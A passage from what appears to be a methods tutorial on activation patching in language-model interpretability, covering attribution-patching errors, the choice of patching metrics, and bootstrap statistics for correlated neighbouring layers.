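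Restoring several layers at once also needs care. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. They advise trying single layers first.

A full sweep takes one run per location, so researchers sometimes use attribution patching, which estimates each patch's effect from the slope of the output at the current state. The estimate can miss a threshold. For example, if a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and a patch raises $x$ from 0.5 to 3, the unit's output rises from 0 to 2, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 0.5 is zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch, along with cancellation, among the method's known problems. It's safer to use attribution patching to find candidates and then patch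 those exactly.

### Which score to use

Patching studies often report the share of the gap that a patch recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{altered}}}{Y_{\text{reference}} - Y_{\text{altered}}} .$$

The result depends heavily on what $Y$ measures. Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, and three patches each add 2 to the logit of the correct one:

| Logit gap before and after | Probability of the correct token | Change in probability | Does the answer change? |
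|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.6 points | No |
| −1 to +1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 points | Yes |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 1.6 points | No |

The patches each add the same amount to the logits, but only the middle one seems important when measured by probability or accuracy. A plot of accuracy by layer can therefore show a sharp jump even when several layers have each added a little.

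Probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's score. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the damaged run gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head known to suppress the name lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold. The same head was easy to detect from the logit difference.

Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that breaks the model can look like a partial repair. Suppose the damaged run gives the correct answer a logit of 2 and the wrong one a logit of 6, while the clean run gives 6 and 2. A patch that breaks the model might reduce both of the damaged run's logits to 1. The difference then moves from −4 to 0, halfway to its clean value of 4, although the correct answer's logit has fallen. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this.

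Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since this takes almost no extra work once the runs are done, and they trust the logit difference most when the scores conflict. Accuracy is more useful at the end, to confirm that a proposed mechanism produces the right answers. If the change might affect more than the chosen tokens, they recommend KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all tokens and so also penalizes changes the researcher doesn't care about.

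The choice of comparison token can create a difference by itself. In the experiment with ordinary instructions and made-up codes, Zhou first chose the base model's most probable wrong token separately for each prompt. The two versions shared a comparison token in only 2 of 468 pairs, so Zhou rescored all the pairs with a shared one. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) warns that layers may seem to specialize because of which tokens a researcher scores. It reports tests repeated with more than one score and with perturbations scaled to the same size.

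### Statistics for neighbouring layers

For a claim about one layer, such as the effect of swapping layer 18, the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. A bootstrap estimates it by repeatedly drawing 500 questions from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recomputing the effect each time. Questions that share a template should be drawn together, because they aren't independent. When the claim is about a training method, the resampling should also include separate training runs, as it did in Zhou's experiment with the codes.

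If the engineer picked layer 18 because it had the largest measured effect of the 32 layers, that measurement is probably an overestimate. Choosing the layer using half of the questions and measuring its effect on the other half avoids this.

Claims about a pattern across depth are harder to test, because neighbouring layers have similar values. If each curve's similarity between layers fades steadily with distance, 32 layers give roughly

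$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx 32 \times \frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

independent observations for a correlation between the curves, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations between neighbouring layers in each. If both are 0.9, the effective number is about 3.4.

Labiosa and colleagues allowed for this with a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of five neighbouring layers instead of single layers and so preserves the similarity between neighbours. A 32-layer model has 28 such blocks. They drew seven at random, trimmed the result to 32 layers to make one artificial profile, and repeated this 10,000 times. The negative correlation they found between divergence and patching success stayed significant for every block length from 2 to 8.

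The bootstrap gives less assurance than it appears to, because it assumes that the curves behave similarly at every depth, and a steady trend breaks this assumption. Suppose divergence rises by one unit per layer and patching recovery falls by one. Resampling keeps each layer's two values together, so every resampled profile with at least two different layers has a correlation of exactly −1. The trend alone would make the result look completely certain. This probably explains how the published p-values could be below 0.001 with only three to five effective observations.

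Comparing the changes from one layer to the next removes a straight-line trend but makes the data noisier. Repeating the measurement on several independently trained models, and treating each model as one observation, would be better still. If five such models were each equally likely to give a positive or a negative correlation, all five would be negative 1 time in 32.
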